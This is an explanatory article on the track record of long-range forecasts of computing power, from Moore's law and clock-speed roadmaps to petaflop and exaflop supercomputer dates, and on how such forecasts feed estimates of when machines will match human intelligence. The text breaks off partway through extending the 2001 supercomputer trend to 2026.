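# How accurate long-range forecasts of computing power have been, and what happens when they are turned into forecasts of machine intelligence

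## What a compute-based forecast consists of and how its errors are measured

Long-range forecasts of computing power extend the past growth of computer hardware ten, twenty or even fifty years ahead. The best-known example is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular interval, and expected this to continue. Other forecasters have extrapolated the speed of the fastest supercomputers, or the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Some have turned the result into a date for machines as capable as people. They reason that a machine's ability depends heavily on its computing power, so predicting when enough computing power will be available gives an approximate date for the ability.

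A forecast of "human-level machines by year X" combines two forecasts, one of how much computing will be available in a given year and one of how much computing human-level ability requires. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the two separately in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He compared robot vision programs with the human retina and estimated that matching a whole brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). He then plotted how many MIPS $1,000 had bought in each year since 1900 and extended the curve, which reached 100 million MIPS in the 2020s.

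Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", the most influential recent forecast of this type, has the same two halves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarises them as the compute needed to train a "transformative" model and the year in which somebody could afford it. Epoch AI calls the compute requirement "significantly trickier" to estimate. Past prices and budgets can be extrapolated, but there is not yet a transformative model whose training compute could be measured.

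The error in a compute-based forecast has two parts. Hardware error comes from misjudging how much computing will be available, and conversion error comes from misjudging what a given amount of computing can do. The two can cancel, so a forecaster who overestimates both the available computing and the computing required by a factor of a hundred will still name the right year.

### What "computing power" measures

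A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a hundred days performs about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, and a machine a tenth as fast takes a thousand days to do the same. Estimates for the brain usually start from a speed, because brains have to respond to events as they happen, whereas the compute used to train an AI model is a total. Some authors write "FLOPS" for the speed and others write "FLOPs" for the total, so the spelling is not a reliable guide to which is meant.

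MIPS, the older measure, counts instructions of any kind, including those that only move a number from one place to another, and it does not rise at the same rate as FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who used a single collection of processor prices and found a tenfold gain per dollar every 5.6 years in MIPS but every 7.7 years in FLOP/s. Over forty years, the gains projected from those two rates would differ by a factor of nearly ninety.

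Transistor counts are an even less direct measure, because they count parts rather than measure speed. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the usual versions of Moore's law as a doubling of transistors every two years and a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. Over thirty years, transistors would increase 33,000-fold and speed a millionfold.

Price-performance is speed divided by inflation-adjusted price. Measuring speed requires choosing a source for the figures and a numerical precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, plots FLOP/s per 2024 dollar for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, and uses 32-bit arithmetic throughout.

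The speed on a manufacturer's data sheet is usually the theoretical peak, which is the number of operations a chip can complete per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. Netlib's *Frequently Asked Questions on the Linpack Benchmark and Top500* (2007) calls this a "paper computation". Intel's Itanium 2, at four operations per cycle and 1.5 billion cycles per second, had a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. Real programs run slower for many reasons, including the compiler and the time it takes to fetch data from memory. The TOP500 list, which has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993, therefore uses a sustained speed, measured while each machine solves a large, dense system of linear equations. This test is known as the HPL benchmark. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* warns that the result, like any single number, cannot capture a machine's overall performance.

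Precision is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. HPL requires 64, but AI models can be trained and run with far fewer, and chips run much faster with shorter numbers. Epoch AI finds that AI chips are on average about 6 to 13 times faster in the formats designed for AI than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is 59 times faster with 8-bit integers, which are not floating-point numbers.

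These figures can differ widely for a single machine. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the Chinese supercomputer LineShine has a peak of 2.736 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) and sustains 2.198 on HPL. It reaches 7.92 on a mixed-precision test, which allows lower precision, but only 0.022, under one percent of peak, on HPCG, a benchmark meant to resemble data-heavy scientific work. The ranking also depends on the test. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, is slower on HPL, at 1.809 exaflop/s, but more than twice as fast at mixed precision, at 16.7. LineShine was still first on the TOP500 (2026) list of November. A forecast of "the fastest computer in 2026" could therefore be right or wrong by a wide margin depending on the test, which the forecast may not specify.

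Even after the unit is chosen, the growth rate depends on which machines are plotted. For 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for models popular in machine-learning research and 2.95 years for only the best-value GPU in each month. Spending has a larger effect than the choice of machines. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, while the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Most of the difference is spending, since training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 is a little over 5. Extrapolating training compute therefore also means extrapolating budgets, which can stop growing for reasons unrelated to chips.

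### The waiting-time formula

Let C be the compute available now and R the compute required. Suppose C grows by g orders of magnitude a year, an order of magnitude being a factor of ten. After T years the available compute is C × 10^(gT). Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives the wait:

T = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) / g

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Cotra's report, describes the last step of such a forecast as "simple division", which is correct once the quantities are expressed as logarithms.

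In Moravec's forecast, for example, R is 10⁸ MIPS. If we assume a round figure of 100 MIPS for $1,000 in 1998, the gap is six orders of magnitude. Moravec mentioned three historical rates of growth: a doubling every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. These correspond to g of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and to waits of 40, 30 and 20 years. The arrival date is therefore 2038, 2028 or 2018, depending on which rate is assumed to continue.

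The value of C also depends on whose computer is counted. Moravec noted that the largest supercomputers of 1998 already did a few million MIPS, which left a gap of only about one and a half orders of magnitude, or five years at a doubling every year. He set that date aside because he thought nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person. In an exchange published the same year (Hanson and Moravec, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the computer of the median researcher or on the largest one available to any researcher. With the figures above, the date differs by some fifteen years depending on which computer is used.

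Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of performance, so R falls over time. Many recent models instead hold R fixed and count the improvement as growth in C, which then becomes "effective compute". Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff, defines this as a measure that combines compute with the quality of AI algorithms. Both methods give the same T, because in the second g is the sum of hardware growth and algorithmic growth. An error about algorithms still counts as a conversion error, even when it is part of the growth rate, because it concerns what a given amount of computing can do.

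Two consequences follow from the formula. If the true requirement is ten times the estimate, log₁₀ R rises by one and the wait lengthens by 1/g years, however distant the date was to begin with. The cost of the mistake depends entirely on the speed of growth:

| What is growing | Rate | g (orders of magnitude a year) | Cost of a tenfold error in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance at its slow rate of about 2011–2017 | tenfold in 10 to 16 years | 0.06 to 0.10 | 10 to 16 years |
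| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 | 1.49-fold a year | 0.17 | 5.8 years |
| Anything that doubles yearly | 2-fold a year | 0.30 | 3.3 years |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold a year | 0.70 | 1.4 years |
| Effective compute | 10.7-fold a year | 1.03 | about 1 year |

The slow rate in the top row is AI Impacts' estimate for the cheapest hardware, and Astral Codex Ten uses the 10.7-fold figure for recent frontier AI. A disagreement about the brain that shifts the forecast date by more than a decade at the top row's growth rate shifts it by a year at the bottom row's. This is a large part of why arguments over R, which once dominated the subject, matter less to forecasts that assume very fast growth.

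If the true growth rate is k times the assumed rate g, a forecast wait of T years becomes T/k, so the error is proportional to the length of the wait. The error is also asymmetric, since a twenty-year wait becomes ten years if growth is twice as fast as expected and forty if it is half as fast. To find k from yearly growth multiples, one has to divide their logarithms. By Astral Codex Ten's account, Cotra and Davidson assumed 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute where the outcome was 10.7-fold. This makes k 1.03/0.56, or about 1.85, so a thirty-year wait would shrink to about sixteen years. Dividing the multiples themselves would wrongly give a k of about three and a wait of ten years.

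When the gap is wider than two orders of magnitude, a twofold error in the growth rate changes the forecast date more than a tenfold error in the requirement R. Growth at twice the assumed rate halves the wait, while a tenfold error in R changes it by 1/g, which is less than half the wait for a gap of that size. However, R can be wrong by much more than a factor of ten.

All this treats the growth rate g as constant, which it never quite is. When g varies, the wait ends in the year when accumulated growth closes the gap, and it never ends if growth stalls before then.

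### Scoring a forecast

Errors in this field need to be measured on a logarithmic scale. On an ordinary scale, a forecast of ten times the true value is off by 900 percent, while a forecast of a tenth of it is off by only 90 percent, so forecasters who habitually guess low would score better. On a logarithmic scale, both are off by one order of magnitude. Farmer and Lafond use logarithms to test forecasts of technology costs. In each test, called a hindcast, they forecast the logarithm of a technology's later cost from the data available at a past date, then compare the forecast with what followed.

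Planners want the error in years, which is the logarithmic error divided by the growth rate. Both the logarithmic error and the error in years are necessary, because a supercomputer forecast that is ten times too high is off by about three years if speeds double annually and by more than a decade if they grow much more slowly.

Vague wording makes forecasts harder to score than the arithmetic does. Moravec's 1998 article predicts that "computers suitable for humanlike robots" will appear in the 2020s, while the caption to its main graph describes a pace that would make such robots possible before the middle of the century. The first is a claim about hardware and the second is close to a claim about robots, so whether Moravec is judged right can depend on which one a reader scores. Cotra likewise asked when the compute for training would become attainable, but people commonly quote the answer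 as a date for the AI itself.

Comparing only the dates of successive forecasts can also make them look stable when the target has changed. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) gives an unusually frank account of such changes. In the 1970s Moravec's requirement was 10¹² operations per second, attainable in about ten years by an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme. By the mid-1980s it was 10¹³, in a $10,000 computer, by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s it became 10¹⁴, in a $1,000 computer, by about 2030. Between the last two versions the target rose a hundredfold per dollar while the date barely moved, because new data showed that prices were falling faster than Moravec had thought. The date also differs slightly from the one in the 1998 article, which put the cheap hardware in the 2020s.

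Selective memory also biases the record, because people retell the forecasts that came true and give names to trends that continue for decades. In 1996, Moravec discounted warnings that chip progress was about to end, recalling that engineers had written many similar articles in the mid-1970s and been wrong. Those failed warnings are reasonable evidence, but a fair sample would also include failed promises of progress. Farmer and Lafond compare nuclear power and solar cells, which both entered practical use in the late 1950s. Solar modules have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity has generally become two or three times more expensive. The only way to avoid this bias is to choose the set of forecasts or technologies before looking at the outcomes.

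Comparing named hardware forecasts with later chips, supercomputers and prices gives the hardware error directly, but there are few such forecasts, and the surviving ones are probably better than average. Statistical tests on dozens of technologies can establish how large an error is normal for forecasts a given number of years ahead, but they don't cover intelligence. The spread among neuroscience estimates of the brain's computing power is a rough minimum for the uncertainty in the computing requirement, R. Dated predictions of machine intelligence show the total error, with the hardware and conversion errors combined. Measured relations between compute and performance come closest to a direct check on conversion, at least for abilities that have a test. Audits of the AI forecasting models published since 2018 can separate the errors parameter by parameter, because the forecasters wrote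 their numbers down, but only a few years of outcomes are available.

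## Transistor and clock-speed forecasts against the record

Moore's law began as a line through five data points. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components (transistors, resistors and so on) on chips developed between 1959 and 1964 (Computer History Museum, *1965*). The number was doubling about once a year. Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) extended the line to 1975.

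Moore counted the components on the most economical chip, which is usually smaller than the largest chip anyone can build. Adding components spreads the cost of the package over more of them but also makes a defect more likely, so in any year the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975, which is sixteen doublings from the single transistor of 1959. He called the rate of increase "a bit more uncertain" over the longer term but saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

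In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that the yearly doubling had held. His evidence for the final year was a new Intel memory chip of 16,384 bits. Ilkka Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), pointed out that Moore plotted this chip at about 32,000 components on his graph but counted it as 64,000 in his arithmetic. Intel discontinued the chip after a few months and did not introduce a 64-kilobit memory until 1979. If we use the figure on the graph, the 1965 forecast was twice too high, which is 0.3 orders of magnitude, or one year at the predicted rate. That is very good for a ten-year extrapolation from five points. The forecast looks worse on Moore's original definition, because the largest chip of 1975 was not the cheapest per component. Tuomi suggests that, going by the number shipped, the 16-kilobit memory chip belongs in 1983.

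The 1975 paper is the better piece of forecasting, because Moore took the trend apart. Since 1959 the area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. Moore put the remaining factor of about 100 down to "cleverness", meaning designs that left less of the surface unused. Chips could go on getting larger and lines finer, but there was little unused surface left, enough for perhaps another factor of four. Moore therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, with chips of several million components by 1985. (The two surviving factors imply a doubling every 21 months.)

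By the mid-1980s Intel had developed a one-megabit memory chip, which had about 2.1 million components because each bit needs a transistor and a capacitor. This is a little short of "several million", but yearly doubling would have given more than 60 million.

The two-year rule has held on average ever since. The table uses Tuomi's figures for Intel processors and Nvidia's published figures for its GPUs, which are among the largest chips in production.

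| Period | Chips compared | Count at start and end | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1975 | Largest chips (components) | 1 to about 33,000 | 13 months |
| 1971–2000 | Intel processors (transistors) | 2,250 to 42 million | 25 months |
| 2001–2016 | Nvidia GPUs (transistors) | 57 million to 15.3 billion | 22 months |
| 2016–2024 | Nvidia GPUs, per piece of silicon | 15.3 billion to 104 billion | 35 months |
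| 2016–2024 | Nvidia GPUs, per package | 15.3 billion to 208 billion | 25 months |

The last two rows describe the same product. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and Blackwell Ultra, which followed in 2025, has the same 208 billion transistors. Whether Moore's law has slowed since 2016 therefore depends on whether a chip means the whole package or a single piece of silicon. Moore considered a similar approach in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper to build large systems out of smaller connected parts. The third row also makes the trend look stronger, because the GPU of 2016 has nearly five times the area of the one from 2001.

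### Clock speed

A processor's clock sets how many steps it takes per second. The industry forecast clock speeds in the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), which experts from the main chip-making countries revised every two years. Companies also used the roadmap to set targets, so its numbers are not pure forecasts. But the foreword to the 2001 edition describes a document that "predicts the main trends" over 15 years, so it is fair to score the roadmap as a forecast.

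*The Quest for Petascale Computing* (Dongarra and Walker, 2001) cited an industry forecast that clock speeds would reach 3.5 GHz (3.5 billion cycles per second) by 2006 and 6 GHz by 2009. The trade publication Design & Reuse (2001) listed the speeds forecast in the 1999 roadmap, and slides by Kahng (2002) reproduce those in the 2001 edition. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2007) gives later forecasts. The final column below shows the fastest desktop processor Intel introduced each year, at its highest rated speed.

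| Year | Cited by Dongarra and Walker | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2007 edition | Intel's fastest new desktop chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | – | 2.1 GHz | 1.7 GHz | – | 2.0 GHz |
| 2005 | – | 4.15 GHz | 5.2 GHz | – | 3.8 GHz |
| 2006 | 3.5 GHz | – | 5.6 GHz | – | 3.7 GHz |
| 2007 | – | – | 6.7 GHz | 4.7 GHz | 3.0 GHz |
| 2009 | 6 GHz | – | – | 5.5 GHz | 3.6 GHz |
| 2015 | – | – | – | 8.5 GHz | 4.2 GHz |
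| 2022 | – | – | – | 14.3 GHz | 5.8 GHz |

The forecast of 3.5 GHz for 2006 was slightly low. The 2001 edition's forecast for the same year, though made closer to the date, was about 50 percent too high. Clock speeds had begun to rise much faster around 1994, by Tuomi's account, and the roadmap committee adjusted its forecasts to the recent pace. The introduction to ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics & Glossary* (2000) gives the "rapid pace of advancement" as the reason for revising the tables. The engineering chapter *Clocking Multi-GHz Systems*, written when the fastest processors ran slightly above 3 GHz, made a bolder forecast that they would reach 10 GHz within five years.

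Intel cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004. The 2007 roadmap cut the expected growth in clock speed from 17 percent a year to 8 percent, which was still far too high. The speeds in the last column grew about 2.5 percent a year between 2005 and 2022. If the committee had kept 17 percent from its 2007 starting point, its forecast for 2022 would have been about 51 GHz.

Some server chips were faster (IBM's Power6 reached 5 GHz in 2008), but Intel did not sell a 6 GHz desktop processor until January 2023, and it runs at that speed only in short bursts on one or two cores. The forecast for 2009 was therefore too high by less than a factor of two and about fourteen years early.

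### Why clock speeds stalled while transistor counts kept rising

Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area. Robert Dennard of IBM worked out the rule in 1974, and it now carries his name. To see how Dennard scaling works, take the approximate power that a chip uses in switching:

P ≈ N × C × V² × f

N is the number of transistors switching in each cycle, C the capacitance of each one, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its former size and lower the voltage in proportion, capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its former value and the transistors switch about 1.4 times faster. The power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half, of its former value. Each transistor also takes up half the area, so the manufacturer can fit twice as many on a chip of the same size, running 1.4 times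 faster, without producing more heat.

All this depends on lowering the voltage. A transistor switches on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold, and if the supply voltage falls, the threshold has to fall too or the transistor becomes slow. But a transistor below its threshold still lets through a little current. This leakage rises roughly tenfold for every 0.1 volts the threshold is lowered, so lowering it by 0.2 volts increases the leakage about a hundredfold. Current also began to leak through the gate's insulating layer, which had become only a few atoms thick. Engineers had foreseen the problem. According to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, work on better insulators began in the mid-1990s, and Intel launched chips with them in 2007. The new insulators reduced the leakage through the gate, but not the leakage caused by lower thresholds.

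The 2007 roadmap shows how far Dennard's rule had already broken down. It forecast that the spacing of the finest features would shrink about sixfold between 2007 and 2022. Under the rule, the supply voltage would have fallen by the same factor, from 1.1 volts to about 0.19, but the roadmap forecast 0.65 volts.

If the voltage stays fixed, the same shrink leaves the power per transistor almost unchanged, at 0.7 × 1 × 1.4. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with each generation. Cooling could not keep up, and the 2007 roadmap held the power of a high-performance chip at about 198 watts from 2008 to 2022. To limit the heat, designers stopped raising the clock frequency, f.

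The number of transistors on a chip had no such limit, because engineers could still print smaller features and make larger chips. Designers used the extra transistors for memory and for more processing units, or cores, each running at about the old speed. Intel introduced its first dual-core desktop processors in 2005, and the 2007 roadmap assumed that the number of cores would double every other generation. Computing power per chip therefore kept growing for work that many cores could share, but programs whose steps have to run one after another gained little.

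A page after quoting the 6 GHz forecast, Dongarra and Walker wrote that clock speeds would probably peak at "a few GHz" within ten years because of the power required. They were right about both the speed and the reason, but they raised the point mainly to argue for superconducting processors, which have not replaced silicon.

### Predictions that Moore's law was about to end

Nobody appears to have systematically counted these predictions. Moravec described two waves of them. During the first, in the mid-1970s, the finest details on chips were approaching 3 micrometres, and engineers warned that light could not draw anything much smaller, that chance variation in the number of impurity atoms would ruin tiny transistors, and that chips would overheat. Manufacturers solved these problems with shorter-wavelength light, more precise ways of implanting impurities and lower voltages. Many of the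 solutions had already existed in research laboratories for years. Chips then held about ten thousand components, and a single piece of silicon now holds ten million times as many.

The second wave came in 1996, when articles in scientific magazines and newspapers suggested that progress might end in about a decade. They argued that electrons would soon tunnel out of the shrinking transistors, that heat was increasing, and that a new factory would cost a prohibitive billion dollars. The forecast was wrong about transistor counts but right to within a couple of years about clock speed, and leakage and heat did cause the stall. Moravec expected that if the old devices failed, new ones such as single-electron transistors would replace them and run perhaps a thousand times faster, but none has replaced them in mainstream chips.

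Fixmer (2002), in *Internet Insight*, was already calling predictions of the end of Moore's law "perennial". Another round came in the mid-2010s, when the industry replaced the ITRS with a broader roadmap for devices and systems. *Looking to the Future* describes how the media took the last ITRS report as a true end to Moore's law. Transistor counts kept rising after that too.

Several trends that people had called Moore's law ended at different times. Yearly doubling was over by the late 1970s, as Moore had forecast. Rapid growth in clock speed ended around 2004. The cost of a transistor, which was the original subject of the 1965 paper, fell as predicted from 2004 to 2012 and then levelled off, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025). The 2007 roadmap had assumed that this cost would drop more than 170-fold by 2022. I think the levelling-off in transistor cost is the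 most serious of the three changes for forecasts of affordable computing, because a chip with more transistors costs more if the price of each transistor stays the same.

Feature sizes have also shrunk more slowly than forecast. Engineers describe them by half-pitch, half the distance from one line of the finest pattern to the next. The 2001 and 2007 roadmaps both forecast a memory half-pitch of 22 nanometres for 2016, and the 2007 roadmap forecast 11 nanometres for 2022. At that pace, half-pitch would have reached 8 nanometres by about 2025. The LessWrong retrospective *the pace of progress 4 years later* reports that the successor roadmap first forecast 8 nanometres for 2028 and now forecasts it for 2033. The retrospective's author had argued in 2021 that transistor scaling was healthier than its critics believed. Over the next four years, the density of the densest chips rose only about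 35 percent, compared with the 300 percent that doubling every two years would have produced. The latest manufacturing processes improved on-chip memory density by less than 20 percent.

### Tuomi, Kurzweil and the question of a steady exponential

Tuomi criticized Moore's law more radically, arguing that it could not end because it "never was valid". Tuomi fitted trends to Intel's processors and found that the transistor count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 processor of the mid-1980s, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. The count rose sharply around 2000, largely because Intel had moved fast memory onto the processor chip, and memory packs transistors more densely than logic does.

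Tuomi most strongly criticized the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months. Moore never proposed that figure, and attributed it to an Intel colleague who had combined the two-year doubling of transistors with rising clock speeds. Applied to transistor counts from 1971 onward, it overestimates the count for Intel's Pentium 4 in 2000 by about 1.4 billion.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argued in reply in 2003 that growth with a varying doubling time is still exponential, and that the trend worth extrapolating is computing per dollar, which was rising long before anyone made a chip.

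Kurzweil was right about the long-run growth of transistor counts. Tuomi's own figures for 1971 and 2000 imply a doubling every 25 months, and a strict two-year rule overestimates the Pentium 4's count by only about a quarter. The trend also continued for two decades after Tuomi called it increasingly misleading. But Tuomi was right that the rate over any one decade is a poor guide to the next. Extending the 54-month doubling time of the Pentium years for another ten years would have produced a forecast about a seventh as large as the two-year rule gives. Tuomi was also right about the 18-month version, which relied on rising clock speeds that later stalled. Kurzweil also believed that the growth of computing was itself accelerating, but the growth of transistor counts has slowed, from a doubling every 13 months before 1975 to one every 35 months per piece of silicon since 2016.

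## Supercomputer forecasts against the record

Moore's law describes a single chip, but a supercomputer contains thousands of chips, so its speed also depends on its owner's budget. Most of the forecasts that give a date concern the petaflop (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and the exaflop (10¹⁸ FLOP/s). They are easy to score because the TOP500 list has kept the same benchmark, HPL.

### The petaflop

The first petaflops workshop met in Pasadena in 1994, when the fastest computer on the list was several thousand times too slow to reach a petaflop. DeBenedictis (2007), in *Frontiers of Extreme Computing 2007*, recalls that the participants arrived unsure whether such a machine was possible and left convinced that it was. A second workshop followed in August 1995. Its draft summary, *Applications and Algorithm Challenges for PetaFLOPS Computing* (1996), estimates that a petaflop machine built from largely commercial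 parts would take 20 to 25 years, arriving between 2015 and 2021. Designers who gave up commercial microprocessors might build one in a decade, at least for specialised work.

Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reached 1.026 petaflop/s in 2008. It used AMD server processors and an IBM chip derived from the one in the PlayStation 3, so the forecast for commercial parts was at least seven years too late. The forecast for specialised machines was almost exact. In 2006 the Japanese institute RIKEN completed MDGRAPE-3, which had a peak of one petaflop/s but could only simulate molecules and never appeared on the TOP500.

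The workshop's "twenty years" was reasonable on the evidence of the time. The fastest computers had gained about a hundredfold per decade over the previous half-century, and at that rate the leading machine of 1995 would be followed by a petaflop machine in about 2014. Growth then sped up. *The Quest for Petascale Computing* (Dongarra and Walker, 2001) drew on seven years of TOP500 lists, over which the leading machine had become 1.8 times faster each year. The leader in November 2000, ASCI White, ran at 4.94 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10¹² FLOP/s). The paper forecast the first petaflop machine for around 2009, about a year later than Roadrunner achieved it. It also forecast that by 2005 there would be a 100-teraflop machine and every machine on the list would run at one teraflop/s or more. Both forecasts came true.

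Predictions of the machine's design were less accurate. The project that grew out of the 1994 workshop planned to use 2,048 superconducting processors, cooled to within five degrees of absolute zero and running at about 150 GHz, but DeBenedictis notes that ordinary silicon reached the target speed first. Dongarra and Walker also cited a more conventional design by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory for a 2.5-petaflop machine in 2010, costing $16 million and drawing 8 megawatts. China's Tianhe-1A matched his forecast of speed and date, sustaining 2.57 petaflop/s in November 2010. It drew half the power he had allowed, but press reports put its cost at $88 million, more than five times his estimate.

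### The exaflop

In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked a group led by the computer scientist Peter Kogge whether an exaflop machine using no more than 20 megawatts was possible by 2015. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the machine that eventually reached an exaflop, explains the power limit. A supercomputer then cost about $100 million and lasted five years, which works out to $20 million a year. Electricity cost about $1 million a year per megawatt, so above 20 megawatts the owner would pay more for electricity than for the computer.

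The group extrapolated the industry's roadmaps and designed several machines on paper. The most aggressive design, described in *Exascale Computing* (Kogge, 2009), had 742 simple cores on each chip and 166 million in all, and would have drawn about 67 megawatts. The other designs needed up to 155 megawatts per exaflop. Kogge concluded that ordinary evolution would produce an exaflop machine "at best 2020ish", with limited memory.

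Opinions differed even within the group. In early 2008 one member, Bob Lucas, expected growth in raw computing power to "continue unabated" and thought exotic technology might be unnecessary. Kogge became more pessimistic. insideHPC's *Is the Party Over for Exascale Ambitions?* (2011) quotes him as writing that an exaflop might not be possible "anytime in the foreseeable future".

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reached 1.1 exaflop/s in May 2022. Kogge and Dally, who had both worked on the 2008 study, audited it in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (2022). They found that Frontier came seven years after DARPA's date and four years after the date given by extending the 2008 curve. The table adds other dates, including the one given by extending the 2001 trend.

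| Source of the date | Exaflop expected | Error against May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's target, 2007 | 2015 | 7 years early |
| TOP500 curve extended from 2008 | 2018 | 4 years early |
| Kogge, 2009 | 2020 at best | about 2 years early |
| Planning target, 2010 | 2018 | 4 years early |
| Dongarra and Walker's 1.8-fold growth, continued from 2000 | about September 2021 | 8 months early |

The planning target comes from *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, which also assumed a price below $200 million. Frontier reportedly cost about $600 million. The first and fourth rows deserve less weight as forecasts because they are goals, which funders set partly to motivate suppliers. The outcome is also in some doubt because, according to press reports, two Chinese machines passed an exaflop in 2021, but their owners did not submit them to the TOP500.

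The oldest extrapolation was the most accurate, partly by luck. From November 2000 to June 2013 the speed of the leading machine doubled every year, faster than the 2001 trend. Kogge and Dally date a slowdown to 2013, and from then until November 2026 the top speed grew only about 1.36-fold a year. By 2022 the slower growth had nearly offset the earlier excess. A forecaster who extended the curve in 2008 mistook several years of unusually fast growth for the normal rate.

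Analysts did not notice the slowdown right away. Kogge and Resnick (2014), in *Yearly Update*, still put the growth of the ten fastest machines at about 1.8-fold a year. Intel's Borkar (2013), in *Exascale Computing*, showed a chart on which successive thousandfold gains took 12, 11 and then 10 years. The step from petaflop to exaflop took 14 years.

### Why it took until 2022

Power was the main obstacle. Dennard scaling had ended, and moving data between chips used more energy than the arithmetic. The group's design would have had about 224,000 nodes, each a processor with its own memory and network connections, and communication between them would have used a large share of the power. Frontier has about 9,500 much larger nodes, each with four GPU modules.

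Oak Ridge's Summit, a 2018 supercomputer, came close to the forecast efficiency. It sustained 14.7 gigaflop/s per watt (a gigaflop/s is 10⁹ FLOP/s), compared with the 14.9 projected in the 2008 design, which was meant for 2015. Kogge and Dally calculate that a Summit 6.7 times larger would have sustained about an exaflop at 67 megawatts. The technology for an exaflop machine therefore existed in 2018, the year the extrapolated curve had given, but nobody was willing to pay for one that used three times the planned power. It took another four years for efficiency to improve enough.

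Public money helped. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier, reports that the US Department of Energy spent more than $300 million over eight years to get six companies to cut power use and make their chips more reliable. Frontier delivers 52.2 gigaflop/s per watt. That works out to about 19 megawatts per exaflop/s, just under the limit that none of the 2008 designs could come close to meeting.

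Kogge and Resnick checked the 2008 projections against the machines built up to 2012. The energy used per operation stayed within the predicted range. Machines made of many small, low-power processors were slower than projected, mainly because laboratories bought fewer racks than the model assumed.

In their own assessment, Kogge and Dally credit the study with predicting that machines would still use ordinary silicon, that clock speeds would stay flat, and that designers would stack memory chips. It also correctly predicted programs with nearly a billion operations running at once. But it did not predict the combination of GPUs with ordinary processors, the rise of machine learning and its short number formats, or the possibility of cooling a 500-watt chip.

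It also overstated the problem of breakdowns. Engineers extrapolated from 2009 error rates and feared that an exaflop machine would fail more often than it could save its work. According to OLCF, failures did become more frequent, but faster storage cut the time needed to save from minutes to seconds. Al Geist, the facility's chief technology officer, told OLCF that the machine had needed none of the exotic technology people expected in 2008, only "very incremental steps". As with the petaflop, experts underestimated how much performance engineers could get from conventional parts.

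### Memory fell behind

DARPA's group wanted a thousandfold gain over the petaflop machines in everything, including memory and the speed of moving data. Frontier's arithmetic is about a thousand times faster than Roadrunner's. Relative to arithmetic speed, however, the memory capacity of leading machines has fallen more than tenfold since 2008 and their memory bandwidth more than threefold. Kogge and Dally call the absolute gains "miserable" and conclude that Frontier met the exascale goals for work dominated by arithmetic but not for work dominated by memory. The paper *Frontier* gives cost as one reason for the shortfall, since the prices of many components did not fall anywhere near a thousandfold.

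Scores on HPCG, the data-heavy benchmark, have risen much more slowly than HPL scores. Japan's Fugaku scored 16.00 petaflop/s on HPCG in 2020 and led until El Capitan passed it. LineShine, the leader in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), scores 22.00, a gain of 38 percent in about six years. The top HPL speed rose fivefold over the same period. A forecaster in 2020 who extended the HPL trend to estimate how much faster a climate model would run could have been wrong by a factor of three or four, even if the HPL forecast was correct.

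### The 2001 trend carried to 2026

Dongarra and Walker drew their lines only as far as about 2010. Carrying the trend on to the present tests what happens when somebody extrapolates seven years of data over 26. The calculation starts at 4.94 teraflop/s in November 2000 and multiplies by 1.8 for each year that follows:

4.94 × 10¹² × 1.8²⁶ ≈ 2.14 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

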